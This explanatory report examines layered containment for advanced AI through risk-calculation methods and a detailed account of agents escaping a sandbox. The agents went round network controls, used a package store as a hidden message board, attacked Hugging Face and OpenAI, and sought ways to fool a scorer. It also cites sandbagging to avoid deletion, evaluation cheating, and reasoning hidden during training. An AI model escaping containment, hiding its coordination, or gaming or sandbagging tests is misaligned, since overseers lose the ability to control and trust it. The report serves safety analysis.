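# Layered containment for advanced AI: combining evaluations, licensing, override systems and sunset clauses

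## What layered containment is and what it has to stop

Layered containment is a way of governing the most capable AI systems with several safeguards, arranged so that one can fail without disaster. The safeguards range from testing a model before its release to international inspections of the data centres that run it. The approach comes from nuclear engineering, where designers assume that any single protection will eventually fail. AI may need the same assumption. In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models and datasets.

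### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The systems involved were frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run it. Engineers rate chips by how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) they perform per second, and measure a model's training by its total FLOP. OpenAI was running its models as agents, with each copy working towards a goal over many steps by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. One set of weights can be used to run as many agents as the available chips can support, and these tests involved tens of thousands of agents.

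Two models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

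OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The company wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The sandbox's one opening let agents install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and that could itself fetch files from the internet.

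OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the trouble back to training runs in the spring. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to make Artifactory send web requests on their behalf, and a month later they had administrator rights over it.

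People at OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders investigating the crash found the administrator-level compromise and rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of that response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July.

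The repair held for a few hours at most. METR dates the earliest of the new runs it examined to about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and at 00:06 an agent reached a public website. The agents soon had a new message board, this time made of folder names. METR found that about 1,200 of them used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed in a public dataset. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers leak their own secrets. By that afternoon agents were running commands on those servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines.

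The agents left the sandbox merely to do better on a benchmark. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test solutions. METR thinks the agents had already worked out how to generate the flags but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face for fooling it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so a designer who considered beforehand what the agents could gain by leaving the sandbox would have correctly concluded that they could gain nothing.

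The attack on Hugging Face ended in two steps, and OpenAI's security team had no known part in either. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face's alarm system, which uses language models to sort security signals, had detected the intrusion by then or soon afterwards, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when the attacker was still unknown. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

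OpenAI's agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own network. An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered everything else, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running their container. OpenAI connected the two break-ins on 20 July and said so publicly a day later. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had overlooked. The 19 July alert came eleven and a half days after the escape of 8 July and almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in May.

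The evidence about the agents' behaviour is stronger than the evidence about the failure of the controls. METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs. However, METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for much of the reading. The evidence about the controls comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, which the security firm CrowdStrike helped to check. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

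OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which scans the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if it would have, the alert might not have stopped the run, because people did receive an alert on 27 June and understood much of what it meant, yet the run continued. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents defying their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

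### Defence in depth and its limits

OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Nuclear engineers call this defence in depth, which means placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could cause. According to Yllera's *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (2017), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first described its five levels in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident. The group later wrote a report on the subject, INSAG-10, which the IAEA published as *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*. As quoted in *Defense-in-depth Principle*, the report defines the concept as a hierarchy of equipment and procedures that keeps the physical barriers between radioactive material and people effective. The levels therefore include the work of maintaining the barriers as well as the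 barriers themselves, and each level exists because the one before it may fail. The five levels remain the basis of the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

NEI Magazine, a nuclear industry journal, summarizes the levels. The right-hand column below gives the OpenAI parallel to each, though the match is loose because a test environment has nothing equivalent to a reactor core.

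| Level | In a nuclear plant | Nearest counterpart in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | A sandbox without internet access |
| 2 | Detect and control departures | The network-scan alert of 27 June |
| 3 | Safety systems and procedures that prevent core damage | Outbound network controls, which refused an agent on 9 July until it went round them through Artifactory |
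| 4 | Limit the consequences of an accident | Stopping the runs on 19 July |
| 5 | Limit the radiological consequences | Hugging Face's lockout and the replacement of stolen credentials |

On paper, OpenAI had safeguards at every level, but several of those levels involved Artifactory. It gave the agents a route to the internet, a way to communicate and a source of administrator credentials. That made it a clear candidate for common-cause failure, where one weakness disables several safeguards together.

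The best-known picture of layered protection among safety specialists is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason introduced in 1990. Each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason distinguished two kinds of hole. Latent failures are poor management decisions or flawed designs that lie dormant, and active failures are errors by people on the front line. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which was a latent failure, and the advice to let the run of 27 June continue was an active one. Hugging Face also had a latent failure, because an old set-up error had given one of its shared accounts administrator rights over several groups of machines, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical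 timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the technology firm noze.

Reason's Swiss cheese model is misleading in an important way here, because its holes open and close at random, whereas agents search for them. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the model directs attention to chance and away from deliberate action. When the network controls refused a direct connection, the agent tried other routes until one worked, and it could share the result with hundreds of other agents. The first hole such a group finds may be a rare misconfiguration that would cause problems in a hospital only once in ten years.

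Nuclear security, which deals with thieves and saboteurs, may therefore be a closer model than nuclear safety. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that fences and sensors are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and need someone to respond. This describes 27 June fairly well, when the sensor worked but protected nothing because there was no response.

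For AI, the best-known statement of the principle is in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report recommends layering safeguards because no single method available today can guarantee safety. Developers control many of the safeguards it discusses, such as how they train a model, what they filter and what they monitor after release. Layered containment adds protections that people outside the company control. The July incident is one reason to add them. One company owned the sandbox, the alarm and the off switch, and the first people to act deliberately against the attack worked elsewhere.

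### Seven layers against three hazards

The layers are these:

- Independent evaluation puts a model in front of assessors from outside the company, who test what it can do and above all what harm it could do.
- Compute licensing requires official permission to own, use or rent computing power above a set amount.
- Limits on self-copying aim to prevent autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help.
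- Human override covers every means by which people can restrict, pause or shut down a running system.
- Incident reporting obliges those who see a failure to tell the people who could act on it.
- International facility checks let inspectors verify what a data centre in another country is doing.
- Sunset clauses end a law, power or licence on a set date unless someone renews it.

These layers face three different hazards, and few of them work equally well against all three.

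Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to adopt groups of agents like its own as the capability spreads. Evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before outsiders get access to it, and licensing limits who can rent the machines for a large attack. Victims can warn others by reporting attacks. Override is much weaker against misuse because it works only while the developer or a cloud company controls the hardware, and an attacker who has the weights can run them on their own machines.

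Loss of control means that a system acts outside human direction in a way its operators cannot readily correct. Override and the limits on self-copying exist mainly for this hazard, and evaluation is meant to warn of it. It is debatable whether the July incident fully qualifies, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they stopped once people at OpenAI decided to stop them. The incident also did not test the limits on self-copying. OpenAI's list of key events includes no copying of weights, so the agents still depended on chips that the company could switch off. If the agents had copied the weights to rented machines, stopping the test runs would not have been enough.

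The third hazard is reckless development, in which a developer trains or runs systems that its safeguards cannot contain. An off switch does little against it, because the person who controls the switch wants to continue. Licences and outside evaluators matter more because they give someone else the power to refuse, and facility checks matter when rival developers are in different countries. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after finding an administrator-level compromise. Its leaders did not know all the facts, which partly excuses the decision, but an outside reviewer with a right to see the May observations might have asked for a longer pause. Sunset clauses address all three hazards only indirectly, by forcing people to review rules written for older models, and they risk letting a useful protection lapse.

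The hazards can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it suspected that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Both guesses pointed to misuse, and both were wrong. The confusion also hampered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their misuse filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff had to finish the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

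## Calculating how much the layers protect together

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a standard way for chemical engineers to work out whether the safeguards on a hazardous process are sufficient. Dow and several other companies developed it in the 1990s, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020). It became the recommended method for British fuel depots after an overfilled petrol tank exploded at Buncefield in 2005.

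The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and estimates how often something would set it off if no safeguard existed. The next step is to multiply that rate by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

accident rate = rate of initiating events × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Chambers gives the example of a depot that fills a tank from a ship 50 times a year. If staff open the valves to the wrong tank on one transfer in 200, the initiating rate is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 a year, or once every four years. Suppose a high-level alarm fails one time in ten and a separate automatic cut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00025 times a year, or once every 4,000 years. The analyst repeats this for every other way the overflow could start, such as a stuck gauge or a ship that sends too much fuel, and adds up the results.

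The final step is to compare the total with a tolerable rate. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, a group of specialists from industry and the regulator, set out such rates in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A scenario that could kill between 11 and 50 people is "broadly acceptable" only if its probability is below one in ten million a year. The guidance also cites a national limit for a whole industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

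### Four tests for counting a layer

*Introduction to Layer of Protection Analysis* (Summers, 2002) sets out four tests that a safeguard must pass to be included in the multiplication. It must be specific, meaning that it can detect the particular event and either prevent it or limit the damage. It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the event. It must be dependable, so that it reduces the risk by a known amount. It must also be auditable, so that people can check regularly that it still works.

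Whether a layer is independent can change from one scenario to the next. The alarm on Chambers's tank uses the ordinary level gauge, so it counts as independent if staff open the wrong valve but not if the gauge sticks. The same applies to people. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the method's originators, warns against counting the same shift or maintenance team twice in one scenario.

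Under the British guidance, a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time. An alarm that only detects danger counts as an improvement to another layer. By this rule, OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the on-call staff who assessed it were parts of a single layer.

Dependability is easy to overestimate, because the obvious component may not be the weakest. Bridges and colleagues describe company studies of pressure relief valves, which failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But between 1% and 4% of the time, staff had mistakenly left a neighbouring valve closed, which blocks the relief valve, even though a tag marked it as sealed open. A misuse filter on an AI model has a similar weakness if engineers can switch it off for a test, as OpenAI did before the ExploitGym runs, so its failure probability has to include the chance that it is off.

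Of the seven layers, only human override and the limits on self-copying can directly stop an event that is under way. Incident reporting can help by bringing in someone with the power to act. The other four mostly apply before an event starts.

A compute licence, for example, can lower the rate of initiating events, because an official can refuse permission to a developer with poor safeguards. It can also make other layers more dependable, for instance by requiring a tested off switch. But revoking a licence cannot stop agents that have already escaped, so someone still has to use the override. Suppose licensing halves the number of escapes and lowers the override's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.1. These two changes already cut the accident rate tenfold, so an analyst who then multiplied by a further 0.1 for "the licence" would be counting its benefit twice.

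Sunset clauses act even less directly. The reviews they force may keep the other layers from decaying. This is valuable because Bridges and colleagues give a layer no credit unless its owner maintains it, but the reviews add no new factor to the multiplication. If a good rule lapses because nobody renews it, the accident rate goes up.

### What a shared cause does to the total

Suppose, using invented figures, that once a year a group of agents escapes its test environment and starts an attack that could kill 50 people. Five safeguards could stop it: a block on outgoing connections, a monitor whose alerts lead staff to stop the run, a barrier against copying the weights, a cut-off at the data centre, and the target's own defences. Each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the probability that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An attack would then succeed once in 100,000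 years on average, a rate twenty times lower than the British limit of one in 5,000 years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all five together. Reliability engineers call this tenth β (beta). If p is the probability that a layer fails and n is the number of layers, then approximately:

probability that all fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The first term is the probability of the shared cause, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The second is the probability that all five layers fail for separate reasons, 0.09⁵, or about 0.000006. The total is about one in 100, so the attack now succeeds about once a century, which is fifty times the British limit. The table shows how the total changes with the number of layers.

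| Number of layers | No shared cause | 1% of failures shared | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 991 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of failures are shared, adding a sixth layer of the same kind lowers the risk by about 0.05%. Adding a sixth layer that the shared cause cannot disable lowers the risk tenfold, to one in 1,000, even if that layer fails just as often as the rest. Reducing β from 10% to 1% among the original five layers lowers the risk almost as much. The formula somewhat overstates the risk because it assumes that the shared cause disables every layer. Many real causes disable only two or three, in which case the true figure lies between the columns.

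Shared causes of failure are a particular problem for software. A report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains that engineers could usually assume older analogue protection systems would fail together only through slow processes such as corrosion. That assumption no longer held once the systems used software. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) says that a shared software design can make systems fail in the same way at the same time. For example, a trick that gets past one AI monitor will probably get past another that runs on the same model.

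The benefit of a second checker therefore depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a human researcher who finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. If the assistant misses everything that the human misses, both miss 20% and the assistant adds nothing. If they never miss the same hazard, they find every hazard between them.

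Agents that search for weaknesses also cause a problem, because the basic multiplication assumes that a layer is rarely challenged. When challenges come more than twice as often as inspections, Bridges and colleagues ignore the rate of challenges and use the rate at which the layer itself breaks. This applies to a sandbox that hundreds of agents probe around the clock. The share of escape attempts that fail is a poor measure of such a sandbox's safety, so its designer needs to know how often a hole opens and how quickly someone closes it.

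### Whether alignment techniques fail independently

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as its developers intend. They point out that ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion, whereas ten perfectly correlated ones would still fail one time in ten. They then compared seven techniques:

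- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those people with an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
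- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

Dung and Mai checked each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail. Four are that the technique costs too much for developers to adopt, that capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, and that AIs collude. The other three are that training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour across many areas (emergent misalignment), that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, and that good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

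| Technique | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
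| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the technique is vulnerable. The two "unclear" entries for iterated amplification are there because the paper's table marks the technique as not vulnerable to faking or collusion, but its text describes both as possible problems.

The three cheapest ways of training on feedback (RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer who combines them gets much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because the only weakness they clearly share is behaviour in new situations, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but Dung and Mai think that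 commercial developers are unlikely to pay for them.

The paper is a reasoned first attempt and does not measure anything. Two techniques can share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. For example, a model that fakes good behaviour might deceive human raters but still be caught by a tool that examines its internal patterns. The table therefore gives some reason to expect a substantial β among training techniques, but it does not give a value for β. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training.

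### Shared causes among the seven layers

The outer layers have their own dependencies, most of which concern information. The table lists the main ones for a system in which the layers use one another's findings.

| Layer | Main effect on the calculation | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Fewer dangerous systems in use | Access and information from the developer |
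| Compute licensing | Fewer initiating events, better-kept safeguards | The evaluator's report, the developer's declarations |
| Limits on self-copying | Can stop an event | The developer's network and credentials |
| Human override | Can stop an event | The same network and credentials, alarms, on-call staff |
| Incident reporting | Faster detection and response | The developer's logs, on-call staff |
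| International facility checks | Fewer initiating events | The evaluator's report, the developer's declarations |
| Sunset clauses | Keeps the other layers up to date | Evaluation reports, incident records |

The evaluator's report is probably the most important shared cause of failure. Suppose an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model cannot break out of a sandbox. The licensing office approves the model based on the report, the developer sets its alarms for a less capable system, and inspectors give the data centre a low priority. One mistake weakens the licence, the alarm and the inspection, even though three different organisations run them. A second evaluator helps only if it uses different methods, since a model that can detect one test may well detect others of the same kind. A cheaper remedy is to set some alarms as though the report were wrong.

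The network is another shared weakness. Agents with as much access to a developer's systems as OpenAI's agents gained on 19 July might be able to stop the alarm from detecting them, copy the weights and obstruct a stop command in the same attack. A cut-off with its own hardware, credentials and staff would still be available.

Using AI as a checker can also create a dependency that doesn't appear on the organisation chart. For example, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. If the model tended to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, that tendency could have affected both the agents and the investigation.

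Money and politics could weaken more layers at once than any technical fault could. A government that feared losing a race for advanced AI might relax its licensing rules, restrict evaluators' access, turn away foreign inspectors and let a safety law expire, all within a few months. The technical safeguards would keep working for a while, but nobody would be obliged to maintain them.

### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

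Bridges and colleagues, who invented the method, provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They say that any figure in such a calculation is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and they regard results below one in 10,000 a year as meaningless. Licensing calculations for nuclear power put the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year, but Bridges and colleagues count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, which is more than 500 times that rate. The comparison is crude because it pools reactors of different designs and ages, but a discrepancy that large is hard to explain away.

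Combined protection is even harder to calculate for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failures may be a poor guide to future ones when capabilities advance quickly. Methods for conventional software are not a good substitute either. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), engineers usually do not measure random failures in software as they do in hardware. Instead, they apply stricter development methods when the target is more demanding. The resulting number largely reflects how carefully people built the software and provides little direct evidence of how often it fails.

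An analyst can also leave out the scenario that matters. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined real calculations from fuel depots, and later British guidance reports that these omitted some initiating events. Before Buncefield, most analysts would have expected spilt petrol to burn in a pool, but there it exploded, and the accident cost about £1 billion. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. The flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, according to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*. An analyst of the ExploitGym runs might also have given escape a very low rate, because the agents had nothing to gain from it.

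The objection is right about absolute figures. Nobody should approve an AI system because a calculation produced a failure probability of one in 100,000. Bridges and colleagues still recommend the method for comparing one safeguard with another, which it can do usefully even with poor data. If five layers share a tenth of their failures, a shared cause is more likely to defeat all five than separate failures are, as long as each layer fails less than about 64% of the time. If they share only 1% of their failures, this remains true up to about 32%. A designer whose probability estimates are all very wrong can therefore still be right to look for shared causes before adding a layer.

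### The objection that more layers can make things worse

The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt the value of layering. Extra layers make a system harder to understand and give an attacker more interactions to exploit. A sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very strong layer would be better. Chris Leong, commenting on the post, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. People may also build many minor safeguards because the main problem, making superhuman AI share human intentions, seems too hard to attempt.

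The argument about capable attackers is a version of the argument about shared causes, because the attacker's skill defeats every layer and β is close to one. It is a strong objection to five software barriers of similar quality, but a weaker one to a stack that includes, say, a physical power switch, which an agent cannot defeat by being better at hacking. To match five ordinary layers and a sixth that is truly separate, a single strong layer could fail only one time in 1,000, and Dung and Mai doubt that any one technique can provide the level of safety needed for catastrophic risks.

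Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add barriers because even a great one can fail, and do not treat extra barriers as an excuse for weaker ones. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice between adding barriers and strengthening existing ones. That seems right, and it is a good reason to do the calculation. In the five-layer example, where a tenth of failures are shared, money spent on a similar sixth layer is almost entirely wasted, while halving the shared causes halves the risk. Sometimes the best way to spend the money will be to improve an existing layer.

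Complacency is harder to quantify. The British guidance warns that depot operators can come to rely on software that was only meant to assist them, such as a reminder that a tank is nearly full. If adding a fifth independent layer makes staff relax, the benefit disappears once each of the other four layers becomes about 1.8 times as likely to fail, which would take a serious lapse. If a tenth of failures are shared, an increase of less than 1% in each layer's chance of failing is enough. Complacency is therefore a strong argument against adding near-duplicate layers, but a fairly weak one against adding a separate layer.

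Unnecessary layers can also cause accidents. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies install far more automatic shutdown systems than they needed, which led to false shutdowns and extra danger each time a plant restarted. They recommend that a company first ask whether the risk is already tolerable, and then whether something other than another shutdown system would reduce it better.

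## Testing what a model can do

Several other layers rely on the evaluator's report, so much depends on the tests behind it, which specialists call capability evaluations.

### From a list of dangers to a decision

Testers first choose which abilities to look for. METR compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies also look for large-scale persuasion, deception of the developer or self-copying. The choice is important because testers get no warning of an ability their tests do not cover. Meta's policy at the time, for example, covered cyber, chemical and biological risks but not loss of control.

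The next step is to set a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must add protection. OpenAI's policy had two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reached High if it helped a novice create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. It reached Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process itself using laboratory equipment. The policy required safeguards before the release of a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

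These thresholds describe real harm, but someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to decide what counts as "meaningful". The companies xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but it is weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the model. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so that testers can watch for the model approaching it.

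Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They switch off misuse filters, supply good tools and allow many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. Only seven of the 12 policies committed the company to this. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model can also hide its own ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

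Undetected cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, checked for cheating in cyber tests where a model has to find a hidden string. Every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others probed the test software for the answer. Asking the model is little help, since models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a result, and they warn that fast release schedules may leave outside testers too little time for such checks.

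The last step is to report the result and act on it. A good report gives the exact version of the model, the number of runs and the effort put into elicitation, because a reader cannot interpret a low score without them. Action depends on a trigger, which is a finding or event, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act. In METR's comparison, nine policies set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

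A trigger also needs a rule for unclear results, which are common. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon, so all three added stronger safeguards as a precaution (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Precaution is the better default because if safeguards had to wait for proof of danger, a developer could avoid them by running weak tests.

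### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times and it never does the dangerous thing. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The same shortcut, three divided by the number of clean runs, works for any large test. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate could mean 10,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails no more than once a day, the tester would need about three million clean runs. At that same 1% rate, an attacker who can try to misuse the model 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

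Finding a common fault takes far fewer runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). At that rate, a tester needs only 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. A single success is enough to show that a model has an ability, provided that the model did not cheat.

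The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are doubtful. In that same test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Running 300 versions of one question also gives much less information than running 300 different questions. Real use can differ from the tests because attackers look for cases that testers left out. The 1% is therefore a best case for the uncertainty that remains after 300 clean runs.

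### Before training ends, before staff use and before release

A developer can test a model at three points, and each exposes different problems.

| Time of test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | Bad habits while they are still visible, and training tasks that reward them | Abilities that appear later |
| Before staff use | Dangers to the developer's own systems | Behaviour that appears only over long, complex jobs |
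| Before release | What the finished model can do, and how well its safeguards work | Models that the developer never releases |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside testing has come just before release and through an external connection to the model. The OpenAI incident shows the weakness of this timing, because a rule requiring tests only before release would not have applied to the company's unreleased research model.

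Testing before staff use has to be more than a formality. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could make wider use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. Long jobs on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. A short review can reasonably justify limited use under close monitoring, with wider access to follow as evidence accumulates. Simulations can also help. AISI built tests that imitate a model's work inside an AI company and used them to see whether early versions of Claude models would sabotage safety research.

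Testing during training can catch evidence that later disappears. Charnock and colleagues explain that a model may openly reason about deceiving its developer midway through training, then stop writing such thoughts down or learn to phrase them innocently, leaving no trace in the finished model. They also cite measurements on OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, showing that the rate at which it wrote about being in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A tester who saw only the final version would not know that training had caused the increase.

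These tests need not delay a release, because they can run alongside training. But a thorough examination needs access to training methods, which developers guard closely. Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with tests that outsiders write and developers run on their own unfinished models. That is a sensible first step, although the outsiders have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

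Testing also has to continue after release. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that even a flawless test covers a system at only one point in time. Users will find new purposes for the model, and developers will connect it to new tools.

### Who does the testing

Developers know their models best and can test them first, but they profit from releasing them quickly. Three kinds of outsider can check their work.

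| Tester | Access | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | None | The developer |
| Government institute | What the developer agrees to share, sometimes including models without filters | No commercial stake, but it needs the developer's cooperation | Taxpayers |
| Private verifier | What a contract or law provides | Weak if the developer can choose and replace it | Often the developer |
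| Embedded evaluator | Close to that of an employee | Stronger if it has no financial ties, but the developer may be able to end the arrangement | Ideally a source other than the developer |

AISI is the clearest example of a government testing institute. It tests leading models before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. As a trusted partner, it can test models with their misuse filters off, which few outsiders can do. But the partnership also gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines.

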